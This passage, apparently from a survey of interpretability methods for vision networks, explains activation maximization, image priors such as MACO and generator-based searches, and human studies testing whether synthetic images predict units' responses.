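Training on fooling images had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 of them to ImageNet as a separate category and trained a new network. Median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88 to 12 percent. Fifteen rounds of such training made no difference for the digit network.

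These experiments complicate the idea of a preferred stimulus, because the image that excites a unit most may be a fooling image, from which researchers can learn little about how the unit responds to ordinary pictures. Most later work on activation maximization has tried to restrict the search to images that are more like ordinary pictures.

### Penalties and constraints

An image prior is a penalty or constraint that keeps a synthetic image close to natural ones. Researchers wrote each of the priors below by hand, and each can remove, along with the noise, something that the unit really detects.

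Yosinski and colleagues apply an operation r after every gradient step, which slightly corrects the image:

x ← r(x + ε · ∂a/∂x)

They tested four such operations.

**Decay** multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below 1. It has the same effect as Simonyan and colleagues' penalty and stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the image. Since the network receives images with the average training image subtracted, decay pulls every pixel towards that average. It can therefore hide a unit's preference for strong contrast, and the search fails if the decay is too strong.

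**Blur** averages each pixel with its neighbours, which suppresses the fine patterns that gradient ascent produces. Yosinski and colleagues applied it only every fourth step to save time. Blurring also weakens real edges and textures, so a unit that detects mesh or fur may appear to respond most to something smoother. Some researchers have instead used a bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas but keeps sharp edges.

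**Clipping small pixels** sets the faintest pixels to zero. Almost every pixel has some gradient, so even the background gets a weak pattern that raises the activation a little. Clipping leaves the main object on an empty background. If the unit also responds to the surroundings, the picture makes it look more specialized than it is.

**Clipping small contributions** removes the pixels that contribute least to the activation, regardless of their brightness. Measuring each pixel's contribution exactly would require rerunning the network with that pixel removed, so Yosinski and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the pixel's value by its gradient.

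To combine the four, they generated images with 300 random settings and chose four settings that complemented one another. Their favorite used blur and a very slight decay, with no clipping. They say a person can nearly always guess the category from a set of images made with it. The result shows that the network contains enough information to produce recognizable pictures, some with a coherent structure more than 100 pixels across. But because they chose the settings by looking for such pictures, it doesn't show that these are closer to what the units respond to than the pictures they rejected.

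**Total variation** is a penalty on the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with brightnesses 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has four differences of 1 and a total variation of 4, while the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The penalty removes speckle and favours flat patches with few boundaries. Like blur, it also suppresses the fine textures that some units detect.

**Jitter** moves the image by a few random pixels before each step, and many researchers also rotate and rescale it. The image then has to excite the unit in all these versions. Suppose a detector's weights alternate between 1 and −1 along a row. A matching pattern of four pixels gives a sum of 4, but moving the pattern by one pixel gives −4, so its average contribution is zero. A broad shape hardly changes when it moves by one pixel, so it remains in the image.

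Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5 percent, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and then shift it again by up to 8 pixels. This biases the result towards stimuli that still excite the neuron after such changes. A unit as selective for angle as Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells would respond less strongly under these rotations.

All these rules mainly control how nearby pixels relate. According to the survey, an image for "bell pepper" may still contain several scattered patches of shiny green skin instead of one pepper. The network may have learned only the skin, or adding another patch may have been easier for the search than arranging a whole object. Some researchers have had moderate success starting from an average of real photographs or concentrating changes near the centre. Others have replaced handwritten rules with a second network trained to generate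 realistic images.

### Building the image from waves

Another approach changes how the search represents the image. Any image is a sum of waves, which look like soft stripes of different widths and angles. The Fourier transform converts pixels into a list of these waves, each with a magnitude (how strong the stripes are) and a phase (where they lie). In photographs, wide waves are much stronger than narrow ones.

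Olah and colleagues run gradient ascent on the waves rather than on the pixels, and rescale them so that broad waves change more readily. In symbols, the image is

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

where z is the list of adjustable waves, w gives more weight to the broad ones, and F⁻¹ converts waves back into pixels. They also adjust the colours so that the search doesn't treat red, green and blue as independent, since in photographs all three tend to rise and fall together. With jitter and the other random changes, and 2,560 steps per image, this gave much clearer pictures than working on pixels.

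This method does not rule out any image that the pixel search could reach, and fine patterns can still form if the gradient keeps pointing towards them. It changes which peak the search is likely to reach in the time available. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or leads it to different images.

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that this was not enough for newer networks. They built images for all 1,000 ImageNet categories in a vision transformer, a type of network described below, and averaged the strengths of the waves. The images contained far more fine detail than photographs do, unlike images from older networks.

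Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes completely. It first computes the average strength of each wave over a large set of photographs, and then adjusts only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), with r fixed and φ adjustable

MACO adjusts only the phases of the waves, meaning their positions, which halves the number of quantities to search and prevents fine noise from taking over. Moving the waves is enough to draw recognizable things because edges form where many crests line up, and experiments have shown that people recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO also needs only two random changes per step, a crop and added noise, while the older method used about a dozen.

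MACO constrains every image to have the same mixture of broad and fine waves as an average photograph, so it can't produce a picture that consists only of fine stripes, even for a unit that responds most strongly to them. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a network may rely on features outside this natural range, including misleading ones that a researcher would want to discover.

Making the images more realistic reduced how strongly they activated the network. In one vision transformer, MACO images had an average class score of about 5. Removing the crop and the noise raised the score to 11.7 but made the images less like photographs. The older Fourier method showed the same trade-off, with a score of 3.2 with its random changes and 12.4 without them. A clear picture from either method is therefore a strong stimulus, but far from the strongest available.

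### Choosing what to maximize

The resulting image also depends on which activations the researcher maximizes. In a convolutional network, maximizing a channel's activation at a single position draws one copy of the pattern inside that position's receptive field. Olah and colleagues more often maximize the whole channel, which rewards a copy at every position and tends to cover the image with repetitions. This repetition comes from the choice of target, so it is not evidence that the channel prefers repeated patterns.

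For a category such as "volcano", the target can be the output unit's score or the probability that the network calculates from all the scores. The usual calculation, called softmax, is

probability of c = exp(score of c) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all categories

Suppose there are only two categories, each with a score of 2 and a probability of 50 percent. Raising the volcano's score to 5 increases its probability to 95 percent, but so does leaving it at 2 and lowering the other score to −1. A search that maximizes the probability can therefore succeed by removing evidence for the other category, without drawing a volcano. Simonyan and colleagues chose to maximize the score for this reason, and found the images based on probabilities less clear. Olah and colleagues found the same, but say another possible cause is that softmax makes the search harder.

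One weakness of maximizing the score is that an image built for the "hartebeest" unit (a kind of antelope) may also excite the "impala" unit, perhaps even more strongly, as Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey. Maximizing the probability instead favours whatever distinguishes the hartebeest from the impala. The better target depends on whether the researcher wants to know everything that raises a unit's activation or only what sets the unit apart from others. The fooling experiments used probabilities, so 99.99 percent confidence in "starfish" means that the starfish score was far above the others, though it may still have been lower than the score for a good photograph of a starfish.

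DeepDream, which Mordvintsev and colleagues presented in 2015, uses a whole layer as its target. It usually starts from a photograph, and the aim is to strengthen whatever the layer already detects. In the version that Olah and colleagues describe, the target is the sum of the squared activations:

target = a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …

The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so a unit with an activation of 10 influences the next step ten times as much as a similar unit with an activation of 1, and the strongest responses grow fastest. If part of a cloud slightly excites a bird detector, the first step makes that part look more like a bird, which excites the detector more, until a detailed bird appears in the sky. Early layers produce strokes and simple ornaments, and later layers produce whole objects.

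The pictures became famous for their strangeness, but they reveal less about any particular unit than an image built for that unit alone, because they mix the responses of a whole layer with the content of the starting photograph. Horizons tend to fill with towers, and leaves with birds and insects. The pictures do give an impression of what a network has learned in training. For example, the network that produced animals in clouds had been trained mostly on pictures of animals.

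### Vision transformers and current models

Many current vision models are transformers rather than convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into small patches and describes each one with a list of numbers. Each layer updates every patch's list with information from all the other patches, however far apart they are. A single position in the list, taken across all patches, acts like a channel, and researchers can build an image that excites it in the same way.

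*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) attributes the limited use of activation maximization to its dependence on tricks and the difficulty of applying it to deeper networks. Fel and colleagues measured that difficulty on two vision transformers and a large convolutional network. They built images for 500 categories and showed them to six other classifiers. When the images came from the convolutional network, one classifier recognized 90 percent of those made with MACO but only 20 percent of those made with the older Fourier method. When they came from the standard vision transformer, the same classifier recognized 50 percent of the MACO images and 30 percent of the Fourier images.

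They then tested 174 people. Each participant in the main groups saw synthetic images for an output unit, then two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and had to choose the copy that would excite the unit more. People who had seen MACO images chose correctly more often than people who had seen images from the older method. The older images did not make people measurably more accurate than seeing no synthetic images. Participants found the vision transformer harder to predict than either convolutional network.

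Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, had more success with a Fourier method that leaves the magnitudes free. In all three convolutional networks and the one vision transformer they tested, it produced red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". The transformer's images were more diffuse, without clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi judged the images by eye and knew the categories. Someone who expects a ladybug may recognize the spots even if the image doesn't help anyone predict the unit's responses, so the result is compatible with Fel and colleagues' experiment.

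Units inside a transformer raise a further problem. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, took the six units that contributed most to a classifier's answer and used MACO to build one image that excited all six. They then scored how well such images preserved the features behind the original answer, on a scale from 0 to 1:

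| Network | Image built from the network's own units | Image built from sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| DINO ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| ViT (transformer) | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (transformer) | 0.08 | 0.89 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features drawn from a large set. MACO worked very well on transformers when it targeted these features, so the image-building method was not the obstacle. Six of the original units were probably poor targets because a transformer spreads the information behind an answer over many units, and six carry too little of it. For the convolutional networks, the original units were better targets than the autoencoder's features.

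Researchers still use synthetic images to compare large models. In *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025) built images for randomly chosen units in five transformers that share one basic design but differ in their training. In early layers, nearly all the images showed simple patterns. In late layers, the units of CLIP, which learns to match images with text, seemed to prefer recognizable things. DINOv2's units seemed to prefer complex abstract shapes, and the other three models' units preferred textures. Since the design was the same, these differences probably come from the training, although they too were judged by eye from a small sample.

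Other work on transformers has gone back to real images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) interprets sparse autoencoder features by showing the individual patches that activate each one most. Many early-layer features are active in only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so the whole image doesn't show what they respond to.

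## Realistic synthetic images and units with several preferred images

Hand-made priors can remove speckle from a synthetic image, but they don't ensure that it shows one whole bell pepper instead of scattered patches of pepper skin. In 2016, researchers began using a second network already trained on photographs. This made the images far more realistic, but it also made it harder to tell how much of each image came from the unit and how much from the second network.

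### Searching over codes instead of pixels

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. During training, each code consists of the 4,096 activations that a photograph produces in the sixth layer of an ImageNet classifier, and the generator learns to rebuild the photograph from these activations alone. Another network learns to distinguish the rebuilt images from real photographs, and the generator's training rewards images that this network classifies as real.

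The search for a unit's preferred image is gradient ascent as before, but it adjusts a code instead of the pixels and leaves the weights of both networks unchanged:

1. Start with a random code, and use the generator to turn it into an image.
2. Run the image through the network under study, and compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the code, working back through the network to the pixels and then through the generator.
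3. Change the code slightly in the direction of the gradient, and repeat from the new image.

With h for the code and G(h) for the image that the generator makes from it, the goal is

h* = argmax over h of [a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖]

The penalty on the code's length is weak (λ = 0.005). The search also keeps every number in the code within a range typical for photographs.

Changing one number in the code can alter a whole object, while a step in a search over pixels changes each pixel separately. Whether it does depends on which layer supplies the codes. Searches over codes from a convolutional layer, where each activation describes a small region, produced repeated fragments. Objects were much more coherent when the codes came from the sixth layer, where every activation draws on the whole image.

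The image for "lawn mower" included grass, which suggests that the unit responds to grass as well as to the machine. The images for an inner unit that people had labelled a television screen detector also showed people on television. Human and animal faces came out badly.

The same generator worked well for a network of similar design that classified places, but less well for two networks with different designs. A blurred image may therefore mean only that the generator is a poor match for the network, so comparing networks by their images is risky. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how recognizable an image was and how strongly it activated the unit.

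### Exciting the unit and looking like a photograph

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, describe these searches in terms of probability. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among real photographs, and p(c | x) the probability that the classifier gives to category c for that image. The probability of the image, given the category, is then

p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)

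where ∝ means "is proportional to". The product is high only for an image that does reasonably well on both factors, as some invented numbers illustrate:

| Image | Relative probability among photographs | Classifier's probability for "bell pepper" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured static | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Lawn | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Bell pepper | 1,000 | 0.9 | 900 |

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each step of the search has separate parts:

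x ← x + ε₁ · ∂log p(c | x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + noise

The ε₁ term makes the image excite the unit more, relative to the other units in its layer. The ε₂ term makes the image more like a photograph, whatever the subject. The noise makes the search visit many good images instead of stopping at one. Earlier methods are special cases of this rule. With ε₂ and the noise set to zero, the rule is plain gradient ascent and produces static. Decay, which shrinks every pixel value a little at each step, corresponds to assuming that photographs follow a bell curve around the average image.

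Nobody can calculate p(x) directly for photographs, but a network trained to remove noise from images can estimate its gradient. The difference between the cleaned image and the original points towards more typical images. Nguyen and colleagues mostly applied this idea to codes rather than pixels, because the earlier generator method kept producing the same picture. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it always produced a close-up against a green background. The nine photographs that excite the unit most look much the same, but other training photographs of cardoons vary far more.

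The first learned prior for codes hardly helped. A version that had to turn each code into an image and back into a code gave much more varied pictures, closer to a random selection of cardoon photographs. This variety helps show what the classifier labels as a cardoon, but it is less useful for finding the strongest stimulus, since many of the images probably excite the unit less than the close-up does.

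### How much of the picture comes from the unit

If a unit detects only the shiny green skin of a bell pepper, a search over pixels covers the image with patches of skin. A search with a generator is more likely to produce a whole pepper with a stalk, because the generator learned from photographs in which the skin rarely appears without the rest. The whole pepper is easier to recognize, but it wrongly suggests that the unit detects whole peppers.

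*Feature Visualization* describes the strength of the prior as a spectrum. Without a prior, the search produces adversarial patterns. A very strong prior makes the search similar to looking through a collection of photographs, and the picture can again include features that merely accompany what activates the unit, like the lawn under the dog.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how strongly their generator biases the pictures it produces. They trained three classifiers, each with 1,000 categories of ordinary photographs and 1,000 of altered ones. They altered the photographs by shuffling their quarters for one classifier, swapping the colour channels for another and blurring the images for the third. Although the generator was unchanged, the pictures for the altered categories showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out details, while those for the ordinary categories often looked normal.

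The generator can therefore produce unrealistic images when these activate a unit most strongly. But each of these classifiers was trained to distinguish altered photographs from ordinary ones, which encouraged it to respond to arrangement, colour or sharpness. Ordinary classifier training may not do this. If a unit responds equally to a whole pepper and a cut-up one, the generator will probably draw the whole one, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

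Editing real photographs provides a better check. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a search for images that would make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images contained branches but no birds. The researchers then removed the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. This confirmed the fault suggested by the synthetic images without relying on the generator.

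### Several kinds of image for one unit

A search that always returns the same picture is especially misleading for a unit with several preferred images. A "grocery store" unit has to respond to rows of produce and also to a storefront seen from the car park. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call each such type of image a facet. They suspected that an ordinary search draws different facets in different parts of the picture, such as bits of red pepper beside bits of green. Their method runs a separate search for each facet:

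1. Collect images that belong to the unit. For a category unit, these are the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its category. For an inner unit, they are the 1,000 photographs or patches that activate it most, out of 50,000 photographs.
2. Describe each image by its activations in one layer of the network, and use these to place the images on a flat map, with similar images close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
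4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
5. Run activation maximization from each of these blurry averages instead of from noise.

The images for the grocery-store unit included rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier and the front of a shop. Those for the "movie theater" unit showed rows of seats and the facade by day and by night. The classifier gave some of the grocery-store images a higher confidence for "custard apple" or "fig" than for "grocery store". This is consistent with the training photographs, many of which show only produce.

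The researcher chooses the number of clusters, so ten pictures don't show that a unit has ten facets. The search starts from the average image, which already has colours and a rough layout, so a picture of a storefront may come more from the photographs in the cluster than from the unit. One could measure how much the search contributed by comparing the unit's activation for the blurry average with its activation for the finished picture. The same caution applies to *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualizes features inside an image-generating network and starts each search from a picture made while steering the network towards the feature.

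*Feature Visualization* offers a way to find facets without photographs. It builds several images at once and subtracts a penalty for their similarity:

goal = a(x₁) + a(x₂) + … − λ · (sum of the similarities between pairs of images)

The similarity depends on which channels in a layer are active at the same positions, wherever those positions are, so it compares textures more than layouts. One unit's ordinary synthetic image showed two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity penalty, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit mainly detects fur. The unit's top dataset examples supported this, and even included a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

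This approach can find a facet that the photographs lack, but pushing the images to differ can also add irrelevant things, such as eyes. It also did not cleanly separate soccer, golf and tennis balls for a unit that responds to balls. Clustering photographs separates facets better. Both methods sometimes reveal facets that seem unrelated, such as animal faces and car bodies.

### Matching the statistics of photographs

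*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) builds an image that produces the same range of activations inside the network as a set of about 50 reference images, instead of maximizing the activation. For a category unit, the references are random photographs of the category, and for an inner unit, they are the image patches that activate it most.

The method compares the activations one channel at a time. For the synthetic image and each reference, it sorts the channel's activations over all positions from lowest to highest. It then averages the sorted lists of the references and changes the synthetic image to reduce the squared differences between values of the same rank in its own list and the average list.

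Suppose a channel detects eyes, and the references have average sorted activations of 0, 0, 1 and 6 at four positions. A synthetic image with several eyes gives 5, 1, 4 and 6. Sorting these values pairs 1 with 0, 4 with 0, 5 with 1, and 6 with 6, so the average squared difference is (1 + 16 + 16 + 0)/4 = 8.25. To reduce this difference, the search has to remove all but one eye. Activation maximization over a whole channel would reward every eye.

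Sorting discards the positions, so this comparison does not control where the eye appears in the image. Layers with larger receptive fields restore some of the spatial arrangement, but the supplement to *VITAL* still lists failures with complex scenes, such as ambulances, and an unrealistic Persian cat.

For inner units, matching activations alone would also copy irrelevant background. Photographs of birds often contain grass, which activates many channels even if the unit under study responds only to beaks. Görgün and colleagues therefore trace the unit's activation backwards and divide it among the earlier units according to how much each contributed. Before matching, they multiply each activation by its share, called its relevance, which brings the activations caused by grass close to zero.

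Görgün and colleagues left relevance out of their main method for category units because of a trade-off they acknowledge between pictures that people understand and pictures that are faithful to how the network classifies images. With relevance, the picture for "agaric", a type of mushroom, showed only the cap and the colour of the spores, which seem to be what the classifier uses. Without it, the picture showed a whole mushroom with a stem.

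To compare methods, they measured how often the network under study and the image-and-text model CLIP each assigned the images to the right category. The table gives these percentages for a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The older method DeepInversion also uses statistics of activations, but it maximizes the category's score too.

| Images | Recognized by ResNet-50 itself | Recognized by CLIP | Recognized by ViT-L-16 itself | Recognized by CLIP |
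|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 99.8 | 68.2 |
| DeepInversion | 100 | 29.9 | – | – |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 44.3 | 3.9 |
| Older Fourier method | 21.3 | 6.7 | 25.3 | 1.7 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 64.8 |

CLIP's outputs measure appearance, since CLIP has no access to the network under study. The network's own outputs are closer to a test of faithfulness, but the test is weak because VITAL imitates photographs from the category. The network would probably classify the resulting image correctly even if most of it had no effect on the unit.

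Görgün and colleagues showed this weakness in another experiment by adding photographs from other categories to the references for ResNet-50. When they added 20, CLIP recognized only 47 percent of the synthetic images, while ResNet-50 still recognized 99.9 percent. The network had not changed, so the difference in the synthetic images came entirely from the references.

To test inner units, Görgün and colleagues measured activation directly, comparing synthetic images with the 50 real images that most excite each of 90 units in ResNet-50. A score of 0.5 means that neither set tends to excite the unit more. VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. VITAL's images excited the units about as much as the top real images did, while the methods designed to maximize activation did worse, at least with the settings used in this test.

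Most of the user study, which had 58 participants, was about how the pictures looked. People rated how well a picture fitted a category name or a set of reference patches, or described a picture in their own words. VITAL did best in all three tasks, but the comparison with patches favoured it because it builds its pictures to match such patches.

A smaller study with 42 people came closer to testing faithfulness. It used the procedure from Fel and colleagues' experiment, in which participants predict which of two partly covered photographs excites a unit more. For inner units, participants chose correctly 95 percent of the time with VITAL, 89 percent with MACO and 87 percent with the Fourier method. The results are encouraging, but they cover only nine inner units, and scores this high make it hard to tell the methods apart.

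### Sampling from a distribution of images

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neither one optimized picture nor a few top examples can represent everything a unit responds to. They propose to describe the response by a whole distribution of images, q. Its average activation has to reach a chosen level m, and subject to that, q should stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p:

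minimize KL(q‖p), with the average of s(x) under q at least m

Here s(x) is the activation, and KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The solution has a simple form:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

The formula multiplies each natural image's original probability by an exponential factor that grows with the activation. The number β, which depends on m, sets the strength of this effect. The 2016 formula is similar but uses the classifier's probability instead of the exponential.

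Take a feature that responds weakly to tennis courts and strongly to tennis balls. The probabilities and activations in this example are invented:

| Kind of image | Activation | Share with β = 0 (natural images) | Share with β = 1 | Share with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything else | 0 | 90% | 67% | 16% |
| Court without a visible ball | 1 | 9% | 18% | 12% |
| Tennis ball | 3 | 1% | 15% | 72% |

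Discarding images with an activation of 2 or less would leave only balls. Zhou and colleagues found a real feature that behaves similarly. At lower activations, their samples showed green surfaces and line markings, often without a ball, and at higher activations a ball was always prominent. They also proved that, for the same average activation, this gradual weighting stays at least as close to natural images as a hard cutoff does.

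To draw samples, they use a diffusion model, a network that makes an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the method predicts the finished image, computes the feature's activation for it and adjusts the image to increase that activation. This only approximates the distribution in the formula, because the exact correction at each step is unknown. The method needs no text, whereas *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a prompt that makes a text-to-image model produce an exciting image, which limits it to what a prompt can describe. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, DEXTER's best image for a feature had an activation of 1.4, compared with about 15 for other methods.

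The main experiment used 100 features found by a variant of a sparse autoencoder in DINOv3, a vision model trained without category labels. Zhou and colleagues tuned each method until its images had similar average activations (16.2 for their own, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer, which adjusts a prompt's internal numbers), then compared how the images looked. Their images scored highest on two automatic measures of image quality, although on one the lead over DiffExplainer was tiny. Four people and two AI models, who weren't told which method had made which images, rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept. All six gave the new method the highest average rating, but its lead over MACO ranged from 0.1 to 2.6 points among the people.

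Matching the activations ensures that a clear picture is not simply a weak stimulus. It doesn't show that the visible concept excites the feature, as another experiment by Zhou and colleagues demonstrates. They added a text description of a great white shark as a second influence on the sampling. As they strengthened it, the content of the pictures changed greatly while the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. They present this as an argument against guiding the search with text, but a prior that favours natural photographs could also change the content without lowering the activation. They accept that such a prior may hide unnatural patterns that influence the model.

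To test the influence of the prior, they replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on photographs of faces. One quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and the other barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. Even with this unsuitable prior, the images scored higher than MACO's on both measures (0.42 and 4.49), so a good score is weak evidence that a picture shows what the feature detects.

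## How well a visualization predicts an artificial neuron's responses

If a picture shows what a unit detects, someone who has studied the picture should be able to predict how the unit will respond to an ordinary photograph. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believed was the first test of this for units inside a network.

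### Choosing between two photographs

In the experiment, one side of the screen shows the participant nine images that activate a unit strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it weakly. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range. The participant picks the one that activates the unit more, and guessing is right half the time. The 18 reference images are either photographs or synthetic images made with the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues, which can minimize a unit's activation as well as maximize it. All the units were channels of InceptionV1.

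The first experiment had 10 participants and 45 units, and the second had 23 participants and 80 units. Accuracy was as follows:

| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second | One strong | about 65% | 73% |

People did little better than chance without any reference images, so the synthetic images helped. But the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had intended only as a baseline, helped more. People also answered almost four seconds faster with the photographs and were more often confident.

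Guessing raises all of the percentages and makes the differences between them smaller. If people know the answer in a fraction k of the trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. On this assumption, participants in the first experiment knew the answer in 64 percent of trials with synthetic images and 84 percent with photographs. In the second experiment, with nine images of each kind, participants knew the answer in 44 and 82 percent of trials, respectively.

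Experts predicted the units' responses no better than lay people. Nine units that researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were slightly easier to predict than random ones, but the difference was not significant. This weakens the suspicion that published pictures are informative only because someone selected them, although nine units is a small sample. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting.

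Photographs have an advantage in this test because the participant also has to choose between photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how networks respond to natural images. That is a good reason to test with photographs, but a correct choice doesn't show that the participant understood the unit. Someone who mistakes a unit that responds to grass for one that responds to dogs will still choose correctly if the new photograph shows a dog on a lawn.

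*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) criticizes the task for allowing another shortcut, ruling out the wrong photograph. Because this is easier for some networks than for others, 50 percent is not a fair baseline for comparing them. Borowski and colleagues' results suggest that people do use this shortcut. Accuracy tended to rise when the screen included weakly activating images, and three participants said these images were important to their decisions.

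### Covering part of a photograph

Someone who knows what causes a response should be able to predict what happens when the cause is removed. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, introduced the test with covered photographs that Fel and colleagues later used. They put a plain square on each of two copies of a photograph that strongly activates the unit. In one copy, the square covered the spot where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, the spot where it lowered the activation least. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. If synthetic images separate causes from things that accompany them, as Olah and colleagues argue, they should help participants more than photographs do.

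Synthetic images helped people about as much as photographs did. Fifty people saw each type of reference image. Those who saw synthetic images were right in 67 or 68 percent of trials, and those who saw photographs, or a mixture of the two, in 66 or 67 percent. People who saw no reference images were right in 60 percent. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63 percent, so people with reference images did only about four points better than a rule that ignores the unit.

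The task may have been too hard to reveal differences between the pictures. One group saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that most affected the unit, and even with this strong hint, their accuracy did not exceed 67 percent. The two researchers who designed the experiment scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, but in many pairs the effects were similar. A square of fixed size also can't cover a feature exactly. The result therefore doesn't support the claim that synthetic images reveal causes better than photographs do, but it isn't strong evidence against it either.

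Accuracy also varied widely between units and between sets of photographs, so scores from studies that used other units, such as the small study by Görgün and colleagues, are not directly comparable. *Sparks of Explainability* suggests repeating the test with directions, which are weighted combinations of units, because single units may be the wrong thing to visualize.

### Larger networks and weaker responses

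*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the two-photograph task to test whether larger networks are easier to understand. They might be, since a network with more units has less need to use one unit for several things. The study compared nine networks, from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

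With photographs as references, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every network. None of the networks was easier to understand than InceptionV1, which was then almost a decade old, and the most modern ones, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, were slightly harder. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in every network where the researchers tested both. They made no synthetic images for the transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method.

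Training the ResNet-50 network to resist adversarial examples made synthetic images substantially more useful, though photographs were still far more helpful.

All these scores come from photographs at the extremes of a unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs. They kept the same reference images but took the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations and chose a correspondingly less extreme weakly activating one. About 13,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 million images activate a unit more than a photograph at the 99th percentile does. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with synthetic images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, which the researchers tried only with photographs as references. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes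 were not reliably easy to predict in the harder versions.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the strongest photographs represent a separate kind of response, which would make the harder test unfair. They looked for a separate cluster of very high activations and found a single distribution that tapered off smoothly. A smooth distribution can still combine responses to different things, such as tennis balls and the courts around them. Even then, someone who has seen only the strongest examples doesn't know how the unit responds to most of the images that excite it. The experiment is therefore direct evidence against using a preferred stimulus to describe a unit's whole response.

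### Automatic measures

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with a program that compares images. It uses DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how similar two pictures look. For each of the two new photographs, the program calculates

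Δ = average similarity to the strong references − average similarity to the weak references

It then converts the two results into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(Δ_strong − Δ_weak)))

Δ_strong is the value of Δ for the photograph that activates the unit more, and α sets how quickly the probability p rises with Δ_strong − Δ_weak. Suppose the strongly activating photograph has average similarities of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the other photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ_strong is 0.3, Δ_weak is −0.1, and their difference is 0.4. With α = 5, a value chosen for this example, p is 0.88. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

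The score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy across individual units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82, because human accuracy on each unit was measured with only about 30 people. To test whether the score could predict accuracy in advance, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, then tested 236 people on them. People did best on the highest-scoring units and worst on the lowest-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

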